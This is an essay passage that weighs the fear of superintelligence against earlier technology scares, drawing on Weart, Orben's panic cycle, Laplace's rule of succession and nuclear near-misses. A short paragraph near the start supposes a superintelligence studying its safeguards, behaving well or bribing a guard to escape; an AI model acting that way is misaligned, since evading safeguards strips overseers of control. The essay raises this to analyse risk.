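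Most fears about superintelligence resemble fears about earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons gave a few leaders the power to kill millions of people who had no say, and many Americans still object to that. In YouGov's 2025 poll, only 11% thought a president should always be able to use nuclear weapons without the approval of Congress, and 53% had little or no confidence in Donald Trump's decisions about them. Gene-spliced germs and "grey goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines) raised the possibility of a mistake that nobody could undo. The inventors of the bomb and of gene splicing warned of the dangers themselves.

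The clearest difference is that a superintelligence might have aims and plan how to achieve them. A germ could kill a great many people and evolve resistance to drugs, but it couldn't plan to escape a laboratory by behaving well or bribing a guard. The gene-splicing safeguards from Asilomar worked against bacteria, which were unaware of them. A superintelligence might study its safeguards and look for a way round them, so the people who fear it doubt that similar precautions would be enough.

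The fear of being outmatched by the technology itself sets this scare apart from the other three, but that fear is not recent. Turing and Good had both described it in relation to computers by 1965, and it is much older in fiction. Spencer Weart, a physicist and historian, found similar stories behind the fear of nuclear energy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Images that shape the nuclear debate*, a review of Weart's book *Nuclear Fear* (1988), summarises the plot: a mad scientist in search of cosmic secrets creates a monster, which runs amok. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, Weart links the film monster Godzilla both to atomic bombs and to the golem, a clay creature of Jewish legend. People were imagining a weapon with no will of its own as though it had one.

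Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* reports Weart's conclusion that nuclear fear has less to do with knowledge of the atom than with psychology, history and culture. Physics Today's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* likewise dates the main images to well before the first nuclear test, in July 1945. H. G. Wells, for instance, had published a novel about "atomic bombs" in 1914.

A fear with old roots in fiction can still be a response to a real danger. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, and 31 years later two real ones destroyed two cities. Čapek's robots were also fiction, but that doesn't show that the danger from AI is imaginary.

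### Do technology scares always fade?

Many people expect the fear of AI to pass because earlier scares did. They often cite the psychologist Amy Orben, whose paper *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes how generation after generation has worried about what a new technology was doing to the young. In 1941, for example, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would rather their children listened to radio plays than used their phones.

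Orben's cycle has four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people blame it for a change in society that already worries them.
2. Politicians gain attention by taking up the cause, and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the questions that earlier researchers asked about earlier technologies.
4. They make progress too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and the worry moves on to that.

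The name comes from Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever, though it rolled back down each time.

*Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, a 2020 podcast from the American think tank ITIF, describes generations of "fear mongers" who blamed books, bicycles, video games and email for society's ills. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper about psychologists' own fear of technology, argues that early concerns about a technology have repeatedly proved exaggerated, and then wrong, once most people used it.

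Orben's evidence does not extend to the fear of superintelligence, because nearly all of her cases concern media and children, from novels to smartphones. She notes that critics in such panics usually worry about what a technology will do to other people and seem to think themselves immune. Researchers who fear superintelligence, by contrast, expect to be among its victims, as Urey expected to be among the bomb's. Her cycle fits the worry that chatbots make teenagers lonely or lazy much better than it fits the fear of losing control of AI.

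Orben complains that people moved on from each old fear before researchers had settled whether it was justified. The worry about radio disappeared because television came along, so its disappearance is weak evidence that radio was harmless.

Part of her argument even supports acting early. She quotes the British scholar David Collingridge, who pointed out that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, society has usually come to depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive. This problem would be far worse with a machine that people could no longer switch off than with a harm such as too much television.

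### Why the choice of cases decides the answer

A fear can fade for several reasons, and only some of them are reassuring. The fear of grey goo faded because the danger was remote and perhaps impossible. The worry about gene splicing faded because scientists took precautions and then found that few were needed. Fear of fallout faded after governments moved their nuclear tests underground, partly because of that fear. People stopped fearing nuclear war for years at a time, even though the weapons remained.

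Nielsen grew up worrying about many of these dangers and later noticed that most of the direst predictions had not come true. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, many people expected population growth to end in disaster. Birth control, the move to cities and better food production largely prevented it, and some people now worry that populations will shrink. Nielsen drew the hopeful lesson that experts often mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution". For decades he thought similar unforeseen progress would make the worry about superintelligence obsolete too, but he now thinks the problem is getting worse.

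Anyone who argues from past scares also has to choose which ones to count. The claim in *Avoiding Irrelevance* covers technologies that most people ended up using, which leaves out any that people restricted because the fears were justified. Even some widely used technologies are clear exceptions. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, after the lead additive had killed workers who made it. Motorists all over the world used the petrol anyway, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

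A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened before: add one to the number of times it happened, and divide by the number of cases plus two. Here it gives the chance that the next fear will prove justified:

- Novels, radio, comics and television, if all four were false alarms: (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 17%.
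- Leaded petrol, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, where all three warnings were right: (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80%.
- All seven together: (3 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) = 44%.

None of these figures is a serious estimate of the danger from superintelligence. They show that someone can get almost any answer by choosing which technologies to list. A fairer list would contain only technologies whose own makers warned of a catastrophe. It would be very short, and two of its entries, the bomb and gene splicing, support opposite conclusions.

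Another difficulty is that every list of old fears about human extinction contains only disasters that did not happen, because nobody would be alive to write the list if a technology had wiped out humanity. This would be true whether the risks had been tiny or large.

Surviving for a long time is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% in each of those 77 years, the chance of avoiding one the whole time would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. The lack of a war so far is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. Nielsen thinks the world barely escaped nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it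 was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

Nobody can know in advance whether superintelligence will prove a real danger, like the atom bomb, or a remote one, like grey goo. To show that it is remote, sceptics would need evidence like that which the academies and Drexler gave about grey goo in 2004, either that nobody is close to building it or that the systems people do build could not run out of control. The first is harder to argue as AI improves, so their case increasingly depends on the second.
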